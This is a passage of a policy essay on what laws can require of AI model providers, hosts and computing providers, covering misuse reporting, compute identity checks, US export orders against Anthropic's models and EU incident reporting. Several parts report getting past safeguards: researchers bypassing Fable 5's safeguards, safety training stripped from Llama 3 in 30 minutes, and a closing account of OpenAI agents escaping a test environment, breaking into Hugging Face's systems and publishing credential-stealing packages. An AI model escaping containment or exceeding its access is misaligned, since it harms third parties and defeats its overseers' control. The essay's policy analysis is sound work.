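OpenAI appears to be far more selective than this. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so 200 referrals a quarter is at most about one for every million users. We can't tell whether OpenAI's reviewers are very accurate or just reluctant to refer users, because the company has not published how many accounts its systems flagged or what the police found.

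The second column is also somewhat too optimistic. A security tester's normal work looks like an attack, so a detector would probably flag honest customers in a cybersecurity programme more often than ordinary users. If it wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for the same nine true ones. The provider can reduce the number of false alarms by using what it learned in the customer check, such as whose systems the customer has a contract to test.

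### Who should have to look?

The arithmetic is a reason to vary a provider's duties by customer. For customers with access to restricted capabilities, the law could require a provider to monitor actively, have a person review the alerts and report what still seems suspicious. These customers can do the most damage, there are few enough of them to investigate, and they can agree to closer monitoring when they apply.

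For everyone else, a lighter duty seems better. The provider would have to report a customer if its staff had reviewed the account and found good grounds for suspicion, but the law would not require it to search everyone's conversations. If the threshold did not require the threat to be imminent, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Tumbler Ridge account under this rule, because its staff had read the conversations. In the illustration, monitoring only the vetted group would leave up to 90 malicious customers unmonitored. This is tolerable only if the public version of the model refuses the most dangerous requests.

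Under the lighter duty, a provider has to report only what its staff find, so it can save itself trouble by employing fewer of them. The law could counter this by requiring providers to publish how many accounts their systems flagged, how many a person reviewed and how many they reported. If the number of reviews suddenly fell, the provider would then have to explain why.

### Designing the duty

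A legal definition of suspicious use should probably focus on a short list of serious harms, such as unauthorized attacks on computer systems, chemical or biological weapons, and killing or seriously injuring people. Use would count as suspicious when a customer's requests, together with what the provider knows about the customer, gave reasonable grounds to suspect that someone intended such a harm. A dangerous topic alone would not be enough, since virologists may routinely ask about lethal viruses.

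"Reasonable grounds to suspect" is the standard for explosives precursors, and it suits dangerous models better than OpenAI's old threshold, which required harm to be imminent. That requirement makes sense for deciding whether to send police immediately, but someone may spend a year preparing a biological attack or a break-in at a power company, and the harm would become imminent only when it was nearly too late to stop. The test should also be objective, as it was for the opioid wholesaler Masters.

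The reporting deadline needs two parts, because an alert does not by itself give grounds for suspicion. The law could give the provider a few days to review a serious alert, and 24 hours to report once the reviewer has grounds for suspicion. Threats to life would go to the police immediately. A complicated case would need a short first report and a fuller one later. Anthropic took ten days to map the spying campaign, which was too long for the organisations under attack to wait for a warning.

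Reports should go to one national unit that is open around the clock and has staff who understand both the models and the crimes. A local police station would struggle to assess a conversation about malware. The unit could pass urgent threats to the local police, as the FBI did in the case of the man who threatened his former girlfriend. Providers often don't know where a customer is, so national units would also need a way to forward reports to each other. When a request comes through a reseller, the provider could report the request and the user's code, and the reseller could supply the user's name.

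A provider that reports a customer in good faith should be safe from a lawsuit by that customer, as American banks generally are. US law limits when a company may disclose customers' communications. Under EU data protection law, a provider may need explicit consent to process sensitive personal data, which it can hardly get from people it has not yet identified. Javadi and colleagues suggest that a law requiring monitoring could solve the consent problem, because the EU rules allow processing for reasons of substantial public interest if the law includes suitable safeguards.

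The protection should also cover a careful decision not to report. If a provider can be sued only for failing to report, it will report too much, as banks do. British Columbia's lawsuit already gives OpenAI an incentive to do this. A provider that followed proper procedures and recorded its reasons should have a defence if its judgement turns out to be wrong, but not if it ignored its own reviewers to protect its reputation.

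The national unit could show whether reporting works by telling each provider, even months later, whether a report led to an investigation and whether the person turned out to be dangerous. The provider could then adjust its classifiers, and the public could compare the number of useful reports with the number of useless ones. The Canadian bill would require companies to count their referrals but not to disclose what came of them, so its figures would have the same main weakness as the American banking figures.

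An appeal is harder to design, because telling a suspect about a report could ruin the investigation. The Canadian bill would forbid social media companies from telling users about reports to the police, though its chatbot provisions contain no such rule. Closing an account can also alert the suspect, who may then open another one, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did at some point. The provider may need to ask the police before it bans someone it has reported.

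A person who loses an account should still be able to challenge the ban in the ordinary way, without learning whether there was a report. An independent body could examine a sample of reports and order the authorities to delete those that had no reasonable basis. Once an investigation has ended and found nothing, the authorities could normally tell the person about the report and let them correct the record. Few people would use this right, but it would give the provider and the police a reason to be careful.

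Providers should also warn each other, preferably about methods rather than people. If one company gave the others a customer's name, a single mistaken suspicion could shut that person out of every capable model. A bulletin that describes a pattern of requests or a set of network addresses does much less harm when it is wrong, because each company still has to find its own evidence. The company could send other providers a detailed version confidentially within days and publish a less detailed one later. That would have answered much of the criticism of Anthropic's November report without telling the attackers how Anthropic had caught them.

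## What can be required of model hosts and computing providers?

When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, no one else receives their requests, so no one else can report suspicious ones. The user may still depend on a host for the model's weights and on a computing provider for rented processors. The host knows which model the user downloaded but not what they do with it. The computing provider usually does not know which model is running or why, only how much computing the user buys.

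### What can a host do?

A host has the most control if it never hands over the model's weights. Algorithmia let developers upload models and, as Gorwa and Veale describe, earned most of its money by charging customers for each query through its API. A host that works this way can do everything an inference provider can. But many people use Hugging Face because they want to study a model, modify it or run it on confidential data, and for that they need the weights.

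Once a host offers a model for download, its main options are to gate, license, label or remove it, and to help the authorities.

A gate requires users to complete a step before they can download a model. On Hugging Face, the person who uploads a model decides whether to gate it. Users then have to log in and share their username and email address, and the uploader can add questions and approve requests automatically or by hand. Meta used such a form for its Llama models and asked for a name, date of birth, country and employer. The form is a much weaker check than OpenAI's passport check, because nobody normally verifies the answers. Meta's licence also allowed redistribution, so other users could post ungated copies on the same site.

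Hugging Face promoted "responsible AI licences", which let anyone download a model but prohibit uses such as harassment. These licences give honest companies a reason to comply and give the developer grounds to sue, but they are unlikely to stop criminals, who can breach them without being detected. Gorwa and Veale call moderation through licences creative but "potentially unsustainable".

Labels warn users about a model's limits or hide it from casual visitors. They work best against accidental misuse, such as a school choosing a model that produces sexual images. A label may only help someone who is looking for a model without safeguards to find one.

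A host can also help an investigation by preserving an upload and identifying the uploader to the police. It can tell them much less about who downloaded a model unless it gated access, because an ordinary download may leave only a network address.

### How have hosts used these powers?

When GPT-4chan appeared in 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it and no proper moderation department. Its staff used the model's public discussion page to work out how to respond. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which is still the main argument against removing a model for what some people might do with it.

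GitHub, a software-sharing site that Microsoft bought in 2018, had faced the same argument over hacking tools. In March 2021, while attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, GitHub removed a researcher's code demonstrating how to do so. Security researchers complained that they needed such code to test defences, and some suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner. GitHub rewrote its policy that June. It now allows tools with both good and bad uses, but it may restrict one that is contributing to a widespread attack. It usually does this by putting the tool behind a login, and deletes it only as a last resort.

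That policy would suit AI models fairly well, because it distinguishes a tool that someone could misuse from one that attackers are using now. However, a model host that waits for evidence of an attack may wait a long time. GitHub can often learn that malware came from its site because the code turns up on victims' machines, but a downloaded model used to write malware stays on the attacker's computer.

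Many users of Civitai, a marketplace for image-generation models, shared small add-on files that teach a model to draw a particular person. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a home computer.

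Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but for years allowed models that could make them. In May 2025, it banned models and images depicting real people altogether, citing new laws and the demands of payment companies. It lost its card processor that month anyway, apparently because it still allowed legal adult content.

Payment companies can influence a host that sells memberships or credits, and they can act faster than a legislature, but they are poor substitutes for a regulator. They decide according to their own commercial risk, need not explain their decisions to the people affected, and may also cut off lawful material. They would have less influence over a free download of a model that is good at hacking, because there may be no payment to block and no obvious scandal for a card company to fear.

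The law has mostly dealt with intimate images rather than the models that generate them. Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act gives victims no right to have a model that can produce such images removed, because the model is not itself an intimate image.

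### What does removal achieve once copies exist?

Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan did not affect existing copies, and anyone with a copy of a removed model can upload it again. After Civitai's ban, the news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. GitHub had similar trouble in 2019, when people kept sharing copies of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women, after its creator withdrew it.

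Restricting downloads to approved users can also fail. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but it could not retrieve the copies.

Removal still has some value. It stops people who would not look further, cuts the model off from the host's search engine and discussion pages, and makes it harder for others to build openly on it. Its value depends on the harm. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the first site has nothing suitable, so removing thousands of deepfake models probably prevents a good deal of abuse. Removal does less to prevent biological attacks, because someone prepared to spend months on a weapon will find a copy elsewhere.

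A model's size also affects how easily it can be distributed without a professional host. An add-on for an image model may be smaller than a film, while the weights of a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. If 10,000 people download a 700-gigabyte model, the host has to send seven million gigabytes of data, which few hobbyists could afford. File-sharing software gets round this by having users send each other pieces of the model, but it is slower and less convenient than a professional host.

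A host's duties would therefore be most effective before publication or in the first hours after it. The law could require a host to identify anyone who uploads a new model above a certain size or capability, and to hold the model back briefly while someone checks whether the developer has tested it for dangerous capabilities. Few organisations can train such models, so this need not mean inspecting every upload, which would conflict with the EU's ban on general monitoring. After publication, a host could be required to act quickly on an order from an authority, block exact copies by their digital fingerprint and warn other hosts. Fingerprints are easy to evade because any change to the file produces a different one, but they would catch re-uploads of the unchanged file.

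None of these duties helps if the developer publishes the model on its own website, or if no law defines which models are too dangerous to publish.

### How much time does an API check buy?

If a provider offers a new hacking capability only to vetted API customers, others can't use it until it is available without vetting, most likely from an open-weight model. The value of vetting therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

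The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, and neither specifically measures hacking or biology. An open model may match a closed one on school mathematics and still be much worse at breaking into a network. The gap could also grow if the few developers it depends on stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

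The hardware needed to run a model may delay attackers further. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. An attacker who cannot rent or buy anything larger has to wait longer for the same capabilities than one with a server.

A few months can help defenders, because the developers of widely used software can check their code with a new model and distribute fixes before attackers have the same help. OpenAI's subsidised programme for water utilities and community banks has roughly this timetable, since the company hopes they will use the money within six months.

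But extra time helps only if defenders use it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, and the attack still disrupted hospitals across England two months later because many computers had not been updated. Small organisations with old equipment may need years to update. In biology a few months would probably help less, because developing a vaccine or equipping laboratories takes much longer than fixing a program.

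A sceptic could reply that customers would be checked permanently for a measure that only delays attackers. By the time a provider has built the system and vetted thousands of hospitals and security firms, an open model may offer the same help to anyone. Attackers could then download that model, and honest customers would still have to go through the checks.

This is a good argument against restricting a capability forever, but not against checks in general. Each new generation of closed models may add capabilities that open models lack, so a provider could restrict the newest capabilities and lift each restriction once the capability is freely available. The check would then cover each new capability for a few months. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much defenders achieve in those months, which nobody appears to have measured.

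API checks could also affect how far open models lag behind closed ones. Anthropic says Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. If that is right, and those companies then publish their weights, weak checks help open models catch up. Better checks might slow this, though probably only somewhat, because the companies also make advances of their own.

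### Can computing providers check who trains a model?

Once a model's weights are public, the remaining control point is the computing needed to run or improve it. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the United States require computing providers to identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing. At the time, American cloud companies had no general duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

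The scheme would apply above a threshold measured in total operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. For example, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Providers would have to cooperate so that a customer could not hide a large project by dividing it among them.

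Above the threshold, the provider would verify customers' identities, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who matched a profile the government considered high-risk. The government could then require it to refuse some of them. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because it would push them towards other suppliers. They also pointed out that a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip.

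The scheme requires little surveillance, since the provider need not read the customer's data. It covers the development of new models and explicitly leaves aside the computing used to run finished ones. One footnote suggests that identity checks might also prevent an AI system from renting computers to copy itself, if every customer had to be a real person or a registered organisation.

### What happened to the 2024 proposal?

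In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or substantially controlled it. The companies would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The rule set no minimum size and would have covered even trial accounts.

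Cloud companies would also have had to tell the department, normally within 15 days, when a foreign customer's purchase could result in a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had provisionally defined such models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a computing cluster above a minimum size.

The department did not finish the rule before Biden left office. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks could in principle have gone ahead, because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. But the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

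The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, had long advised that renting out computing power was a service and not an export. This left a gap in the export controls on chips, because a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips without a licence could still rent them in another country.

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that export law covers. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and four senators from both parties backed a Senate version. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS require licences and impose penalties where the use of an item "could pose a serious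 risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself require anyone to identify a customer. The House text would also require the Commerce Secretary to inform Congress about planned rules and the risks they address.

### Who has to identify whom under the November 2026 rule?

BIS acted before the bill became law. It filed a rule on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

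The rule covers computing provided to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100 chips would exceed the limit, as would 223 of the newer B300s.

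Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 500 to a Chinese company and 300 to a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent. Those 800 chips together exceed the limit, so the seller needs a licence. The seller is expected to find this out by getting information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether persons from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt.

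The seller therefore depends on another business's checks, much as a model provider depends on its reseller. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the seller must keep records of those checks. Even if the data centre serves no such customers today, the seller must warn it that it will need a licence if this changes. The data centre is then responsible for getting the licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that data centres that already provided significant computing to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, which means by mid-February 2027.

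According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when a permitted customer uses the rented chips to train or supply models for covered companies. An Indian firm that rents 1,000 H100s to run a model for clients in Shanghai could therefore create a problem for the data centre and its chip supplier. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

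The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows why officials wanted sellers to ask more questions. The company rents computing power to Chinese companies and is under investigation in the United States on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed told NPR that its business is lawful (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

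The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to issue all of it, because BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a new law. BIS's claim that renting out a data centre mainly to a Chinese company has been restricted since 2023 also surprised many lawyers. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

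Congress may settle the question of authority. Eastland, a journalist who covers the chip trade, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act includes limits on remote access by Chinese AI firms.

| Measure | Who identifies whom | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
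| Egan and Heim's scheme | US computing providers identify their largest AI customers | Total operations; the government would set the number | Proposal by researchers |
| Commerce proposal of January 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify foreign customers and their owners | None for identity checks; provisionally 10²⁶ operations for reports on AI training | Apparently no final rule |
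| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody directly; BIS could write the rules | None | Passed by the House only |
| Rule of November 2026 | Overseas data centres identify customers with ties to the listed countries; chip sellers obtain evidence of those checks | More than 12 million TPP for those customers | In force |

The November rule imposes several of the duties found in the law on dangerous goods. Sellers have to inform data centres, keep records and stop a sale that lacks a licence, and data centres are expected to identify their customers' owners. But the rule focuses on the customer's nationality rather than its conduct. A data centre does not have to ask a French customer what it is doing, and there is no general duty to report a customer who seems to be planning an attack.

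The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered American cloud companies, so the two measures would have complemented each other. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced models. This changes little for model hosts, since that control never applied to weights a developer had published.

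### Why do the thresholds miss a downloaded model?

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, so a computing provider is almost certain to notice such a customer. The November threshold is low enough to cover much smaller projects. The 758 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

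However, the rule counts how much computing a customer can use at once, not how much it uses in total. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for two years would stay under the limit but could still perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. It could also divide its work among data centres that are not linked. Egan and Heim's measure of total operations would detect the long rental, and would detect the divided work if the providers shared information.

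Running a finished model takes far less computing power. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so one token takes roughly 74 billion operations. Ten million tokens, which is several million words and probably plenty for one person's attack, would take 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A cluster at the November threshold could in theory perform them in one second. The model fits on a single server with eight H200 chips, whose computing capacity is about 1% of the threshold. Some newer models are larger, but even a few servers would be far below the threshold.

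Removing a model's safeguards also takes little computing power. In 2024, the researcher Dmitrii Volkov reported stripping the safety training from the largest Llama 3 model then available in about 30 minutes on a single chip. That is too little computation to reach any threshold designed for training runs.

A government could lower the threshold to one server, but the rule would then cover universities, small software firms and hobbyists who rent a few chips for an afternoon. The provider couldn't tell these customers from an attacker, because it sees only how long the chips ran. It could learn more by inspecting what runs on them, but Egan and Heim's scheme would then lose its main advantage, which is that the provider doesn't have to look at customers' data.

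Separating the duties makes more sense. A computing provider could identify all customers who rent advanced chips, as the 2024 proposal would have required for foreign customers, and investigate only the largest. The identity check would help the provider respond once someone else notices an attack, though it would not reveal a small attacker in advance. If a hospital traced an intrusion to a rented server, for example, the provider could tell the police who was paying for it, preserve the evidence and shut the server down. An attacker who owns a suitable machine, or settles for a model small enough to run on a gaming card, would not need a computing provider.

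## What have governments required of model providers so far?

A model provider usually knows more than a host or a computing provider about who uses its model and how, so it is the obvious business to regulate. Most laws on model providers require them to test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. In June 2026, the US government instead ordered Anthropic to keep two models away from foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

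### The order of 12 June

The week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order expressly created no mandatory licensing, and Anthropic had given the government an early look at Fable 5. Anthropic released a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, at the same time to a small group of vetted organisations.

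Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a licence requirement anyway. His letter to Anthropic, seen by Bloomberg and quoted in its report in Business Standard, barred the company from exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" without an individual licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

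Export officials call this an "is informed" letter. It lets them impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a general rule, and they had used such letters for Nvidia's chip sales to China. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and also covered the company's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic says it had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people.

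Lutnick did not say in his letter why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could also bypass the safeguards.

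Anthropic objected that the order was out of proportion to the discovery. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the results in the Amazon report. It also argued that no provider can make safeguards impossible to bypass, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

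Anthropic ran these tests itself and was losing business every day the models stayed off. Still, if the comparison is right, the order failed Kraakman's reliability test, because a foreign attacker could get the same help from a Chinese model. The government's best answer is that it had to consider more than the results in the report, because there was a much more capable hacking model beneath Fable's safeguards and one small gap might have been a sign of larger ones. Anthropic says no tester had found a way to unlock the model's hacking abilities broadly, though it expects someone eventually will.

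### Why couldn't Anthropic exclude only foreign users?

A provider that must exclude a class of customers needs a way to identify them. A network address suggests where a user is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither reveals citizenship. The order covered a Canadian living in Ohio but not her American neighbour, even though their accounts could have looked the same to Anthropic.

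Many users had never had to show an identity document, and documents would have solved only part of the problem. An American driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship, and the holder of a foreign passport may be a US permanent resident, whom US export rules generally treat like a citizen.

Many users also reached the models through an employer's account or a cloud catalogue. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have needed thousands of employers and several cloud companies to sort their users by nationality that evening.

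The partial reopening two weeks later shows how much easier it is to work from a list of names. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable to everyone, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government knew exactly who would be using it. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, so the government apparently no longer insisted on separating staff by nationality at organisations it trusted.

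The lesson is narrow, since 90 minutes is too short for almost any new check. With six months' notice, a provider could ask customers for their citizenship when they sign up and require business customers to ask their staff. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to establish users' nationality.

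Even a perfect nationality check would have been a weak remedy for the gap in Fable's safeguards. An American criminal could have exploited the gap as easily as a foreign one, and nearly all the foreign users had presumably done nothing wrong. The order makes more sense if the government was mainly concerned about foreign intelligence services, as its legal grounds suggest.

### What ended the order?

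Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then, the company had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

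The last commitment resembles the duty to report suspicious transactions in explosives precursors, but it is much vaguer. Public accounts don't define malicious activity or give a deadline for reporting it. In its list of commitments, Anthropic says it will tell the government about significant misuse patterns and ways round its safeguards, and share its threat reports before publication. That sounds more like threat bulletins than reports on particular customers. The commitment also applies to only one company, and the sanction for breaking it is another shutdown, which would punish every user of the model.

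Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. The government had first demanded that Anthropic sort its customers, but it settled for better safeguards and more information. None of the published commitments requires Anthropic to establish who its customers are.

Around the same time, officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners but did not order it to, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI complied and told the government who those partners were. Such a request would have been hard to refuse after what had just happened to Anthropic. Asking was probably also a far less disruptive way to limit access, because OpenAI could choose the customers before it released the models.

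### Is access to a model an export?

The June order depended on treating a foreigner's use of a model as an export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, American law already treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country. But an API customer gets only the model's answers, not its weights or source code.

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter:

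- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The department's export regulations allow it to require a licence from a particular company when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found the letter new in several respects. The department had tried to control a model's weights, in a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce, but never the model itself. It had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access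 Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had this power.

The order's weakest point seems to be its worldwide scope. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would want these models. But the second ground concerns particular countries, and the department used it to require a licence for every foreigner, including allies' citizens and people who had lived in the United States for years. The first ground is broader, and a court might have deferred to the government on national security.

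Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, written before the order, argues instead that some of a model's answers are exports. Detailed plans for a missile guidance system are controlled information whether an engineer or a model wrote them, and a user in China who obtains them has received an export. The article treats the company that runs the model as the exporter because the company decides who gets access. It could be liable under civil law even if the user tricked the model into answering.

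The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, and each model gave information that would probably count as controlled defence data in at least one category. The test was small, and nobody checked the information's accuracy by building anything from it.

The outputs theory fits existing law better than the order did, and it would leave most uses unrestricted, since few people ask for missile designs. However, providers would find it extremely hard to apply. An expert may need hours to decide whether a single document is controlled, and the answer can depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent. The June order avoided the need to classify each output by restricting every use of the model, including harmless ones, but users could still misrepresent their nationality or location.

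Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, on which it had built its product, and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

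The Commerce Department withdrew the order before any court decided whether access to a model is an export. Members of Congress from both parties had asked for the order's legal basis. When it withdrew the order, the department reserved the right to reconsider, and nothing in the outcome prevents it from sending a similar letter to another provider. Its November rule on overseas data centres partly avoids the question of whether access is an export, because it requires licences for shipments of physical chips.

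### China controls the transfer of models

China seemed at first to be considering a similar restriction. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* reported that the Commerce Ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access. Two of the report's three sources said the talks covered both closed models and more open ones.

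The draft rules that China released on 16 October are narrower. According to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, foreigners could broadly keep using Chinese models through websites and cloud platforms, but the government would control transfers of what a foreign company needs to run or reproduce a model itself. A model would be covered if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it placed among the world's top ten in certain rankings, which the draft doesn't specify.

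The Chinese draft is therefore almost the reverse of the US government's June order, which restricted people who would never receive the weights. China would let such people use the model and restrict those who would receive the weights. A Chinese provider would need to know who was going to hold a copy of the model, but not the nationality of everyone who used its website, so it would have far fewer customers to check.

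The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that running a covered model overseas would count as an export, though a provider that used its own equipment there might get a licence automatically. Z.ai sells its models through AWS's cloud catalogue, so a new model large enough to be covered might need approval before AWS could run it, even though the same customers could use it on Z.ai's own site.

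The draft's effect on open-weight models is uncertain. The draft would exempt open-source technology that is already public and simplify licensing for exports that involve open-source technology. But one person briefed on the matter told Reuters that, in the worst case, developers might have to keep separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model. If the rules delayed the release of weights, vetted access programmes elsewhere would have more time before open models caught up, but honest researchers would also have to wait for the models. Reuters' source on the timetable expected China to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

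### What must providers report under existing law?

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law in force for providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers whose models pose systemic risk to test those models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to a provider because of the model it has developed, and they don't include identifying customers.

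The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists limiting API access to vetted users as one way to reduce risk, along with filtering requests and holding back the weights at first. Limiting access is optional, because a provider can choose other safeguards if they reduce the risk enough. The Code also does not specify how providers should vet users.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that Article 55's reporting duty relies on a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote for AI systems, such as medical devices, before they added the rules on general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.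 Harm to property appears to mean physical damage, so many cyberattacks would not count.

The European Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the Code contains similar wording. Neither document binds courts or providers that have not signed the Code. LawAI, a research group on AI law, argues that both documents should cover attacks carried out by a model as well as attacks on one.

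OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests the wording matters. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. It had not reported an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI may have thought the law did not cover the May incident.

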